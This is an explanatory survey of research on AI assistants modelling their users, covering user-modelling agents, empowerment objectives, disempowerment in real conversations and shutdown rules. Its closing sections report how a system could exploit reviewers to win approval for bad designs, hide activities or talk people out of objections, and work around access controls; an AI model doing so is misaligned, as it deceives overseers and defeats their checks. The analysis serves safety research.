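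The Model Spec is OpenAI's counterpart to the constitution. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a model working as an agent should fill in details its instructions leave out, while carefully controlling real-world side effects. When instructions conflict, the model should follow both the spirit and the letter of those with higher authority, so it also has to work out what their authors meant.

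An assistant could do all this with an implicit model of the user. Several research groups have tested whether it does better with an explicit one, or when trained to predict the user.

### A separate agent that models the user

Coding agents usually treat each session as if it were the first. If someone asks for a web scraper, a program that collects data from websites, the agent doesn't know which code library they prefer, even if they told it last week. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ToM-SWE*, gave the job of remembering and interpreting the user to a second agent. The coding agent can consult this user-modelling agent at any time, and tells it to update its memory after each session. The memory has three levels:

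1. complete records of past sessions;
2. an analysis of each session, covering what the user intended, how they seemed to feel and what preferences they showed;
3. an overall profile that combines these analyses.

When the coding agent asks for advice, the user-modelling agent starts from the profile, looks up older sessions if needed, and replies with suggestions and a confidence score. One sample profile describes a senior developer who likes concise answers, wants questions at the start and always labels data types in their code. This profile is an explicit model of a person, but it consists mostly of preferences and habits and has no entry for the developer's mistaken beliefs about the code.

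Zhou and colleagues tested the pair on two benchmarks built from SWE-bench, a collection of real issues in open-source software, each with tests that check whether a solution works. In both, the agent receives a vague version of the issue and can question a user, simulated by GPT-5, who has the full description. In Ambiguous SWE-bench, all the users follow the same instructions. For Stateful SWE-bench, they used 453 real coding sessions to create 15 user profiles, each with 20 past sessions that the agent can consult. Some of these users are difficult. One answers only the first of several questions, usually in under fifteen words, and ignores any question asked after work has started.

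The results with Claude Sonnet 4 as the coding agent were:

| | Issues resolved, Ambiguous | Issues resolved, Stateful | Simulated user's satisfaction, Stateful (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent alone | 51.9% | 18.1% | 2.57 |
| With user-modelling agent | 63.4% | 59.7% | 3.62 |

The paper's abstract and results section give these figures for the stateful benchmark, while its introduction gives 13.5% and 57.4%. Both pairs differ by more than 40 percentage points.

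The user model probably helped mainly by showing the coding agent how to ask for information. The agent lacked a full description of the problem, which the simulated user had and would share if asked in the right way. The tests come from the original issues and take no account of the user's preferences, such as a liking for concise answers. If the benefit came from better questions, that would explain why the coding agent alone did so much worse on the stateful benchmark, and why adding the user model almost closed the gap. The size of the benefit would then depend on how closely real developers resemble the simulated ones. Many real developers would presumably rather answer a badly timed question than let the task fail.

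Satisfaction and success usually went together, but not always. The rate of cases in which the agent failed but the simulated user was still highly satisfied rose from 8.8% to 21.5% with the user-modelling agent. Zhou and colleagues read 44 of these cases and concluded that the users were rewarding systematic work and clear communication, and that the agent had not misled them. They count the higher rate as an improvement, though a developer whose software is still broken might disagree.

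Zhou and colleagues also gave the system to 17 professional developers, who used it on their own work for three weeks. Over 209 sessions, it made 174 suggestions, such as adding a test for a new function or keeping edits small. The developers accepted 74% of them unchanged and another 12% after modifying them. One developer said it helped them write out rules they had already given in earlier conversations.

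The study had no comparison group, and for privacy reasons the researchers did not collect the code or the conversations, so it can't show that the developers worked faster or wrote better software. Zhou and colleagues don't claim it does. Accepting a suggestion to add a test also takes very little effort. But the study shows that real people mostly recognised the preferences the system attributed to them, which no experiment with simulated users could establish.

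### Separating the user model from its other advantages

The user-modelling agent had both the user's history and a model for interpreting it. To separate their effects, Zhou and colleagues tested a coding agent that could search the raw records of past sessions itself. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this reduced the share of issues the agent resolved from 18.7% to 14.4%. With Claude Sonnet 4, it raised satisfaction to 3.09, an improvement about half as large as the user-modelling agent's. The searching agent did worse than the user-modelling agent with every model tested. The raw history helped the stronger model, but much of the benefit came from interpreting it.

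In a preliminary test on 100 tasks, a single coding agent that also did that interpreting itself resolved only 27%. Zhou and colleagues think it had too much complex information to manage at once. If they are right, some of the pair's success comes from dividing the work, and a second agent that took over a different distracting job might have helped too.

None of these comparisons included a coding agent with the same amount of extra computation but no user model. The user-modelling agent in the main experiments was also always Claude Sonnet 4, so weaker coding agents had help from a stronger model. A test of costs partly answers this objection. When the researchers used GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, to model the user, it added about two cents to sessions that typically cost $1.08, and the two agents together still resolved 38% of a sample of 100 issues. An addition this cheap seems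 unlikely to double the success rate just by providing more computation.

*SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a more direct control, though its AI agents deal with each other, not with users. In its 160 workplace scenarios, three to five agents must share information by public or private message without revealing secrets. In one, a manager, a human resources agent and a finance agent plan layoffs, and the human resources agent must not reveal that a certain employee is on protected leave. The overall score, from 0 to 1, combines how well agents share what they should, ask the right colleague for what they need, obtain it quickly and protect secrets.

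In one version, each agent keeps notes on what every other agent knows, doesn't know, wants and thinks of it. In the control, the agents keep notes of the same structure and length, and update them equally often, but the notes are about their own plans. The results for GPT-4o were:

| Agents' notes | Overall score | Sharing | Asking | Privacy violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.153 | 0.438 | 0.153 | 9.2% |
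| On their own plans | 0.329 | 0.472 | 0.332 | 7.1% |
| On the other agents | 0.402 | 0.542 | 0.274 | 2.7% |

About 70% of the improvement in the overall score came from keeping structured notes at all, so without the control, the study would have overestimated the benefit of modelling others by a factor of more than three. But modelling others accounted for about two-thirds of the reduction in privacy violations. This makes sense, because an agent that doesn't track who already knows something can't easily tell who must not learn it. For asking questions, notes on other agents were worse than notes on plans.

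YS and colleagues ran this control only on GPT-4o, an old model. GPT-5 started from a much higher score, 0.526, and the notes on other agents raised it only to 0.605. GPT-5 had its lowest rate of privacy violations, 3.8%, with a checklist that reminded it to look for leaks but did not ask it to model anyone, compared with 7.6% with the notes on other agents. Stronger models may already keep track of what others know without written notes, in which case an explicit model adds less.

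An experiment on role-played conversations also suggests that some of the benefit may not come from understanding the other person. In *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on situations such as two friends camping with one blanket. Some models learned only what to say, while others learned to write down mental states first. Writing down mental states raised a Llama model's average across three ratings from 4.45 to 5.15, but the gain was only about 0.2 for two Qwen models. The researchers chose training examples by how well the simulated conversations went and did not check whether the guesses about mental states were accurate. Writing the guesses also gave the models extra computation before they spoke.

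### Interpreting requests and predicting replies

Some requests leave out information that an assistant could work out from the situation. *Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) tests whether agents can do this in a grid game. In one problem, a simulated person walks up to a red door and says, "Can you get the red key?" The gem they seem to want is behind both that door and a yellow one, so a helpful agent brings both keys. On 20 such problems, agents using GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as 52 human participants. The comparison slightly favours the agents, because they had seen seven worked examples and the people had seen only two.

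Interpreting a request correctly does not guarantee a better result. Saad and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which theory of mind improved understanding between people and an AI agent in a shared task but did not improve the team's performance. *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, an October 2026 paper, cites work by Gong and colleagues, who found that improvements on static theory-of-mind tests may not carry over to live interaction.

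In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to use its predictions about the user. The assistant writes a draft and predicts how the user would reply. If the predicted reply sounds dissatisfied, it revises the draft, up to three times, before showing it to the user. It can also ask a question instead of writing a draft. During training, a simulated user replied to the discarded drafts as well as the final one, so the assistant could compare every prediction with an actual reply. The assistant was a small model, Qwen3-8B, and a larger model from the same family played the user.

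Zeng and colleagues compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning, allowing both to generate up to the same amount of text per turn. They also trained a version that still drafted, predicted and revised but never learned from the user's actual replies to its drafts.

| Training method | Maths | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 48.9 | 17.9 |
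| Draft and revise, no training in prediction | 77.8 | 47.0 | 18.0 |
| Draft and revise, trained to predict replies | 79.6 | 51.1 | 19.1 |

The last two rows show how much learning to predict the user helps. The gains are modest, at 1.8, 4.1 and about 1 point, and each is only one or two times the standard error of the individual scores. But prediction training also helped in all three tasks when the researchers removed a small penalty for taking up the user's time, so chance is a less likely explanation than any single result would suggest. Users of the full method also wrote 8% fewer replies in coding and 17% fewer in writing than users of the version without prediction training.

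It is less clear that the assistant learned about the user's mind. In the maths task, the simulated user has the reference answer, and its reaction to a draft depends largely on whether the draft is right. An assistant that learns to predict this reaction may mainly be learning to find its own mistakes. The writing task is a better test of whether the assistant understands what a person wants, because the simulated user has a particular article in mind and the request leaves most of it unspecified. Even there, the assistant could use behaviour-reading to predict what the user will say. The same doubt applied to AssistanceZero, the house-building assistant.

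The assistant's questions suggest that it learned something about when information was missing. It stopped asking questions entirely in maths, where the problem was fully stated, and almost stopped in coding. In writing, questions made up about a third of its actions. When Zeng and colleagues encouraged it to ask more often, its scores fell in all three tasks. They consider a study with real users the most important next step, because the assistant might not predict real people as well.

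### Thoughts that users don't write down

Researchers know a simulated user's unstated wishes because they wrote them into its instructions. To learn what real users are thinking, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ThoughtTrace*, asked 1,058 people to chat with one of 20 AI models about everyday tasks of their own choosing. During the conversations, participants privately recorded why they had sent a message or what they thought of the reply. The dataset contains 10,174 of these thoughts. One user asked for help preparing for a trip and received a standard checklist. Their notes show that they were anxious because they had little experience of travelling abroad, and that they found the checklist generic because it overlooked the conference they were going to. But their next message only asked for a more structured breakdown.

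Jin and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to infer users' thoughts from the conversations. Another model judged how closely each guess matched the thought the user had written down, on a scale where 2 meant minimal overlap, 3 partial overlap and 5 full agreement. The average was 2.93 for users' reasons and 2.54 for their reactions. These scores don't necessarily mean that the models reasoned badly, because several different thoughts can lie behind the same message. The right one may depend on facts the user never mentioned, so a person reading the conversation might also guess wrong.

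When the researchers gave models users' private thoughts along with the conversation, the models' predictions of the user's next message improved from 21.6 to 30.6 out of 100 on average. The researchers also used the thoughts for training. They had a model rewrite responses that had dissatisfied users, then trained a small model to prefer the new versions. On a general test of instruction following, the trained model won 47.9% of comparisons when the rewrites used private thoughts and 44.0% when they used only users' follow-up messages. Some of this difference may be due to the amount of training data, because the thoughts revealed about 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction and the messages only 450.

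These results support the claim that knowing what a user thinks makes an assistant more useful, but they also show that models fail to infer much of this. An assistant can sometimes get the missing information by asking, as REVOIR does. The dataset is limited to tasks done in ten-minute windows, and writing down a thought may have made it sharper. The dataset also leaves out whatever the users were not conscious of, including ways the conversation might be bad for them.

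### Approval and longer-term interests

A user can be pleased with an answer that harms them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in real conversations with Claude. They describe people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A conversation rarely shows someone's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for such harm. For example, an assistant might confirm a user's delusion, tell them whether their partner is a bad person, or write every message they send to someone they are dating.

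Claude models classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, which they found in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). In these cases, the assistant agreed emphatically with what the user already believed, or expressed confidence about something it couldn't know, more often than it invented facts, which was rare. The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling. An assistant can therefore do harm by attributing mental states too readily, for instance by telling a user what their partner intends after hearing only one side.

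Sharma and colleagues compared these problems with users' approval in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs up than average. The researchers then looked at conversations with signs that the harm had actually happened. Approval was still above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they had acted against their values or accepted judgements that weren't their own.

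This difference is likely because people in the second group often knew something had gone wrong. Some had sent messages the assistant wrote for them and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". People who had come to believe in a conspiracy against them mostly kept believing it, so they had no reason to complain. Like the rater who approves a false report of a completed backup, they gave a sincere rating based on a false belief. In this sample, users' immediate approval matched their longer-term interests only when they could see the harm.

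The ratings don't prove that users prefer harmful answers to better ones. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People who leave ratings may also differ from other users, and the classifications contain errors. But if users generally noticed and disliked this kind of influence, approval rates should have been lower.

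Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model trained on preferences would encourage disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited such answers, generated 32 responses to each, and used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to choose among them. The share of disempowering answers did not change much when there were more responses to choose from. This is better than the users' ratings alone would suggest, but it also means that optimising for this reward model would not reliably remove the problem.

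An assistant that models only what its user will approve of has no reason to correct a false belief that the user is happy with, such as the smoker's. None of the experiments on coding, maths or writing tested whether an assistant would correct such a belief, and approval is probably a better guide in those areas than in others. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for disempowerment in under 1% of conversations about software development and about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle.

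## Helping people without inferring their goals

An assistant that guesses what its user believes or wants can guess wrong, and improving its guesses takes more training, more memory or a second agent. This effort may be unnecessary. Developers could give the assistant a simpler objective, such as keeping the user's options open, which it can pursue without knowing which option the user wants. They could rely on a large network to learn what it needs to know about people, without building a separate component for this. Or they could remove the need to guess by letting the assistant ask questions, testing its work or giving it fixed rules.

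### Empowerment

The simpler objective that researchers have developed furthest is empowerment, which measures how much a person's actions influence what happens later. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005, and Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, used it to train assistants. For a person in state s,

empowerment of s = the maximum, over all ways of choosing actions, of I(A; S | s)

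I(A; S | s) = H(S | s) − H(S | A, s)

Here A is a sequence of the person's actions and S is the state that follows. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The mutual information, I, is how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about that state.

Suppose someone is leaving a hallway by one of four doors, each to a different room. If they are equally likely to choose any door, there are 2 bits of uncertainty about where they will end up. Knowing their choice removes all of it, so their empowerment is 2 bits. A fifth door into one of the same rooms would not increase it. If a robot locks two of the original four doors, their empowerment falls to 1 bit. If every door led to a random room, the person could still end up anywhere, but their empowerment would be zero because their choice would make no difference.

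Du and colleagues simulated a person trapped among heavy blocks on a grid, with an assistant that could move the blocks but didn't know which square the person wanted to reach. One assistant inferred the goal from the person's movements. Another moved blocks to increase the person's empowerment. These are the results over 100 trials with the person surrounded in the middle of the grid, with failed trials left out of the averages.

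| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |
| Infers it from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers it, with every square a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

Goal inference was faster when it had a short and correct list of candidates. Otherwise, the assistant sometimes put a block on the square the person wanted. The person then waited beside it, so the assistant had no new movement to learn from and neither made further progress. The empowering assistant took about twice as long but never got stuck. An assistant with a better human model might have treated the waiting as evidence, so the failures are stronger evidence against this kind of inference than against inference in general.

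Du and colleagues also tested the idea on 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land between two flags. A copilot program could override the player's controls. It had no information about where the flags were, but it had a record of the player's last 20 inputs. Calculating empowerment exactly would have been too slow, so the researchers estimated it from how widely the lander's final positions varied across ten simulated random sequences of moves. When they added a small bonus for this variation to the copilot's reward, successful landings rose from 17% to 33%. The copilot had learned to steady the lander, which made it easier to steer.

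The empowerment bonus was added to the ordinary reward for landing between the flags, so this experiment supports using empowerment alongside a goal, not in place of one. A larger bonus made the copilot override the player and hover, because landing would have left the lander with no options.

### The link between empowerment and reward

People don't act at random, and many of the futures open to them are ones they would never choose. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, therefore measured the influence of the actions that a person actually takes. They call this effective empowerment:

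effective empowerment = the expected sum, over all times t, of γ^t × I(a_t; s⁺ | s_t)

In this formula, a_t is the person's action at time t, s_t is the current state, s⁺ is a randomly chosen later state, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. To estimate the formula's value, the researchers trained networks to predict how likely a future state is, with and without the person's action as an input. The assistant receives more reward when the action makes a larger difference to these estimates.

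They also proved a connection between this quantity and what people want. If J is the person's average reward, β is how reliably they choose good actions, and e is about 2.718, then for γ close enough to 1,

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β / e) × J.

A person with high effective empowerment must therefore have at least a certain average reward. Quadrupling the empowerment doubles this minimum. The proof needs three assumptions:

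- The person is Boltzmann-rational, which is also what RLHF assumes about raters.
- The person's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states of the world, so no state is more likely than another to be one they value.
- Some combination of behaviour by the person and the assistant gives every state a chance of occurring.

The second assumption is the hardest to accept. In a real kitchen, far more people want the tea in the cup than on the floor, and an assistant that ignores this discards useful information. The theorem also averages over every reward the person might have had, so it guarantees nothing about the one they do have. And a guaranteed minimum doesn't make the most empowering assistant the most helpful one. The theorem makes empowerment a reasonable objective when the assistant knows nothing about the person.

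The method did well against the alternatives that Myers and colleagues tested in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a program that imitates human players in the person's role. In one cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91.3 with the empowering assistant, 69.3 with an assistant that moved at random and 39.2 with one that inferred the person's reward. In the other two kitchens, the inferring assistant scored about the same as the random one. The inferring assistant was therefore a weak opponent, and AssistanceZero later inferred people's plans successfully in a much larger game. The Overcooked experiments also included no real people.

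### Stopping where the person has a choice

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to coding assistants in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. Assistants often suggest a long block of code that starts well but then relies on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. The paper's method, Empower, teaches the assistant to write the obvious part and stop.

The training material is a collection of finished programs. Empower cuts each program at a random point and has a language model estimate the probability of each token, or word-fragment, that comes next. It multiplies these probabilities together and keeps the longest continuation whose product stays above a threshold. Suppose a programmer has typed "for i" and the program continues like this:

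| Next token | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| in | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| range | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| ( | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| n | 0.3 | 0.19 |

With a threshold of 0.5, Empower keeps the first three tokens and trains the assistant to suggest exactly those. The fourth token sets how many times the loop runs, so the programmer chooses it. Empower uses the threshold only to select training examples. In use, the assistant relies on what it learned in training about where to stop.

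A predictable keystroke adds little to a person's empowerment because an observer learns almost nothing new about the finished program from it. Its mutual information with the future can't exceed its entropy, which is low when the keystroke is easy to guess. An assistant that types the predictable parts leaves the person with the actions that have more influence. But an action can influence the text without being important. For example, naming a variable "total" instead of "result" changes every later line that uses it without changing how the program runs.

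Ellis and colleagues first tested Empower with a language model, Gemma 3 27B, as the programmer. On 554 competition problems, a small Llama assistant trained with Empower more than doubled the success rate of the strongest alternative. They report an average improvement of 192% over ordinary fine-tuning, which used the same programs but cut the suggestions at fixed or random lengths, so the gain came from choosing better places to stop. Gemma had also written the training programs, so the assistant was trained on the style of the programmer it would help. However, success rates also improved when a different model played the programmer.

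Then 18 people each worked on a Python problem with two assistants, without knowing which was which. One used Empower and the other was the same model without training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

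Empower made 38% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 31% higher rate. They accepted slightly fewer in total, roughly 17 each compared with 21, so the benefit was mostly that they saw fewer unwanted suggestions. The untrained model it was compared with is an easier baseline than the one in the simulations, and neither comparison included an assistant that tries to work out what the programmer is building.

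The two experiments also used different thresholds. The threshold was about 0.80 in the simulations, which would keep only two tokens in the example above, and about 0.06 in the study with people, which would keep all four. This setting determines how much is left to the person, and the researchers chose the lower value because participants in a pilot study tended to prefer it.

### What these methods still assume about people

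Empower does not represent the programmer's goal, but it depends on a model that predicts what programmers type next. That is a human model in the broad sense, specifically a behaviour-reader, and it does not represent beliefs. This is a drawback because common mistakes are predictable, so the assistant can learn to complete them. Ellis and colleagues did not remove incorrect programs from the training material. A programmer who wrongly believes that a list starts at position 1 would get help acting on that belief.

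Maxi, the boy in the false-belief test, illustrates the same problem for the original measure. He can open the cupboard or the drawer, and only the drawer contains chocolate. His empowerment is the same whether or not he knows this, because it depends on what his actions could bring about, not on which one he will take. An assistant that maximised his empowerment would have no reason to tell him that his mother moved the chocolate.

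Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, criticise the measure for a related reason, that it has no clear connection to achieving goals. In their alternative, the assistant considers every goal g that a person might have and estimates C(g), the probability that someone with that goal would achieve it, reduced for delay. Then

power = log₂ of the sum, over all possible goals g, of C(g)².

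Someone who is certain to achieve whichever of four goals they choose has 2 bits of power, as in the hallway. If each attempt succeeded only half the time, they would have 0 bits. If Maxi wants chocolate, he will look in the wrong place first, so telling him about the drawer increases his power. But the assistant can only work this out if its model of how people behave includes what Maxi knows. Heitzig and Potham accept that their method needs a model of what people do given each goal, including their limited knowledge and rationality. It avoids only inferring which goal they have. Beliefs are more central to this method than to some forms of goal inference.

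Empowerment also remains a guess about what people want. Ellis and colleagues describe it as a special case of an assistance game, in which empowerment stands in for the reward that the assistant can't see. The designers assume, once and for everybody, that people want more influence over the future. This is a good guess about someone trapped behind blocks, but a bad one in a case that Myers and colleagues give. Having a child limits where a family can go on holiday, so an assistant that protected the family's options would try to talk them out of having one.

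People also choose to hand over control. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the high ratings for potentially disempowering conversations could partly reflect a robust desire to defer to others. They don't regard deference as harmful in itself, and they don't count it as disempowerment when someone who uses GPS forgets how to navigate by the stars. But an assistant can also convince someone of a false conspiracy theory, and that person may act on it very effectively. By the mathematical measure of empowerment, that person could be highly empowered, so maximising that measure would not prevent the harm that Sharma and colleagues found.

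### Other people in the room

An assistant that gives its user more control may take control away from someone else. A manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms leaves fewer good rooms for the rest of the team. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on small grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that served only the user. They counted a layout as disempowering if the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. Each figure is for 100 layouts.

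| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The problem is real, but it is a weak argument for returning to goal inference, which did more harm in every row, with a statistically significant difference in the last two. Yang and colleagues think the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that obscured what the user wanted, and froze the bystander to remove that noise. The empowering assistant assumed the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's options, so it had less reason to interfere. It still harmed the bystander in other ways. In one layout it stayed on the bystander's goal, and in another it left the bystander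 shut in a corner because opening the corner did not help the user.

To remedy this, Yang and colleagues used a further set of layouts to test an assistant rewarded for the empowerment of both people. In 106 of these layouts, an assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. Rewarding it for both raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward. The assistant also has to know what actions each bystander can take, which becomes unrealistic in a crowd.

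Adding up empowerment treats a bit of power as equally valuable whoever has it. Heitzig and Potham's objective instead gives priority to people with little:

combined power = −log₂ of the sum, over all people, of 2^(−ξ × that person's power)

The number ξ sets how strongly the objective favours equality. With ξ at 1, two people with 2 bits each have a combined power of 1. If one has 4 bits and the other has none, their combined power is slightly below zero, although they still have 4 bits in total. So far Heitzig and Potham have worked out the consequences only for simplified situations. The formula counts every possible goal equally, including goals most people would not want an assistant to make easier.

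### Leaving the user model to the network

Even if an assistant needs a model of its user, developers may not have to design one. Language models have improved greatly on tests such as FANToM without a component built to model minds. A designed model can also be too narrow, like the profiles in ToM-SWE, which left out a programmer's false beliefs. A network that learns its own model of the user isn't limited to the categories its designers thought of.

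But an assistant will only learn about users if something in training makes that worthwhile. In Lunar Lander, the copilot trained without the empowerment bonus still had a reward for landing in the right place and a record of the player's recent inputs, which were the only clue to where that was. In principle, it could have learned to infer the goal. Du and colleagues trained it with a simulated pilot that pressed the wrong control 30% of the time. That pilot landed successfully in 11.6% of attempts alone, 8.5% with this copilot, and 30.7% with a copilot trained with the bonus. PPO's failure in the Minecraft game had a similar cause, a reward too noisy to learn from.

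Those networks were small and started with no knowledge of people, so they are poor evidence of how much a modern language model could learn. But their difficulty with the reward also applies to larger networks. If training rewards only a rater's approval, a larger network has more capacity to learn about raters but no additional incentive to learn about users.

The performance argument for a separate user model is probably getting weaker, since structured notes about other agents improved GPT-4o's results much more than GPT-5's. The better reason for an explicit model may be that people can read it. A programmer who sees "prefers short answers" in a profile can delete the line if it is wrong, but would have to discover the same mistake inside a network before correcting it.

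### Questions, tests and rules

Asking people is often the easiest way to find out what they want. Ellis and colleagues avoided questions because they interrupt a programmer's work. REVOIR limits the interruptions, but only by simulating how the user might answer, so choosing a good question requires a model of the person.

An assistant can ask a fixed list of questions without inferring the person's goals. Passport applicants all answer the same questions, and this works well because the form's designers knew in advance what the office would need. Predicting what information will be needed becomes harder as tasks become more varied, and no designer would have thought to include a question about scorpions in the bedroom. Answers also reveal only what the person believes. A smoker who thinks the habit is harmless will sincerely say so, but the assistant still won't know whether they would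 want to smoke if they knew the risks.

If a program has to sort a list of customers by name, a test can check the order perfectly without the person's opinion, and the assistant doesn't need to know what anyone thinks. But whoever writes the test has to decide whether "name" means first name or surname. For many programs, someone has already made such decisions, and modelling the user would then add little to correctness.

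A test of the finished program also leaves out whether the assistant was any help in writing it. Ellis and colleagues wanted to measure this in their simulations, so they gave each correct program a score of

0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

and each incorrect one a score of zero. A programmer who read 1,000 tokens of suggestions and wrote 200 to get a correct program would score 0.82. The test decides whether the program is correct, but the numbers 0.1 and 0.5 are assumptions about people, namely that writing a token costs them five times as much effort as reading one.

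Rules are most attractive for safety, where a wrong guess can do serious damage. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own models. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page draft is meant to keep people in meaningful control of very powerful AI. Microsoft intends it to guide the development of models from 2027. Two of its requirements, described in THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), are that a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

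A shutdown rule has an advantage over the reasoning in the off-switch game, where the robot's deference depended on how reliable it judged itself and the human to be. A system that reliably follows the rule will stop no matter how sure it is that stopping is a mistake. It doesn't need to estimate anyone's rationality, and getting better at predicting people gives it no new reason to disobey.

A rule of always obeying the off switch also applies when the person using it is wrong. A self-driving car that followed this rule would stop if a toddler in the back seat pressed the switch, so the rule has to say who may use it. Verbal instructions are also less clear than a switch. If a user tells an agent in the middle of a long job to "leave that for now", they may mean the current step or the whole job. The agent can stop everything to be safe, but doing so at every ambiguous remark would make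 it very tiresome to work with.

"Work around" needs even more interpretation. Suppose the agent that backs up a company's files lacks permission to open a folder, but finds a copy on a shared drive that it can open. Backing up the copy breaks no access control, but it may defeat the purpose of one. The administrator probably meant to keep the agent out if the folder contains salaries, but would want the copy saved if somebody set the permission by accident. The agent could follow the rule without deciding which explanation is right, by leaving the folder out and reporting the problem. It would still have to recognise that the administrator might object to something the system allows.

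## The argument that modelling the evaluator makes AI less safe

Developers might have reason to leave out a human model, even a useful one, if it made the system more dangerous. Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, made this case in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most intellectual work, and wanted safety researchers to put more effort into systems that don't model people.

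They distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge whether they are getting it, such as approving whatever looks good in the time available. They use "human models" to mean models of those procedures. A reward model fits this description well because it predicts raters' choices.

### What approval proves

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine asking an AGI to design a public transport system for a new city. Its developers first test it on data from invented cities, some of them very odd. The designs look sensible and are supported by figures and arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant would trust these designs more if the system had produced them without modelling people. If the system knows about transport but little about its reviewers, its designs most likely look good because they are good.

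Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose that one design in ten is good, and that reviewers approve 90% of the good designs and 5% of the bad ones. Then

P(good | approved) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.67.

Now suppose that the system knows what reviewers look for and can make 60% of its bad designs look good:

P(good | approved) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.14.

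Six out of seven approved designs are now bad. The reviewers would probably not suspect this, because they would be approving 63% of all designs, up from 13.5%, and might conclude that the system had improved.

A system that models people might also design better transport, since people will use it. But the system would have to raise the share of good designs from 10% to 57% to bring the probability back to 0.67.

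Kumar and Garrabrant describe the problem as the loss of an independent audit. They compare it to an exam. When a student studies past papers instead of the subject, their mark increasingly reflects an ability to pass exams rather than knowledge of the subject.

Leaving out human models doesn't completely solve the problem, because developers change a design when they find a flaw in it, so over many rounds they tend to keep versions whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker than the pressure on a system that optimises against a model of its reviewers, because it acts only when somebody reviews a design, rather than all the time.

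The jump from 5% to 60% happens only if the system uses what it knows to win approval. A system with the same knowledge could instead warn reviewers about flaws they were likely to miss. If its warnings cut the share of bad designs that they approve from 5% to 1%, an approved design would be good with probability 0.91. Kumar and Garrabrant accept that people have a preference for not being fooled, which a system could learn and respect. They worry that developers would be relying on the system to have done so, and could not use reviewers' approval to check whether it had.

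The argument also assumes that the audit consists of human judgement. A simulation that measured how long passengers wait for trains would remain informative no matter how well the system understood its reviewers, though someone would still have to decide how much waiting matters.

### Errors in a system that knows what people value

The second argument in *Thoughts on Human Models* concerns bugs. Suppose a programming mistake reverses the sign of a system's objective, so that it pursues the opposite of what its developers intended. If the objective was to solve puzzles, the system may just leave many puzzles unsolved. If the objective was to satisfy human preferences, the system would use its model of those preferences to pursue what people most want to avoid. Something similar happened in the simulations of misread feedback described earlier, where a wrong assumption about a person's choices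 led a robot to pursue the opposite of that person's goal.

Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that a small change to the design of a system that models people could produce one that manipulates them. A good model of what people will overlook and how they will respond makes it much easier to hide an activity from them or talk them out of an objection. A third danger is that if a system accurately represents and cares about what people value, an outsider who wants to control the system can threaten those things.

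These points are about the worst outcomes, and they don't show that a system without human models would cause less harm overall. A system that has no model of what people value could do a lot of ordinary damage without detecting it.

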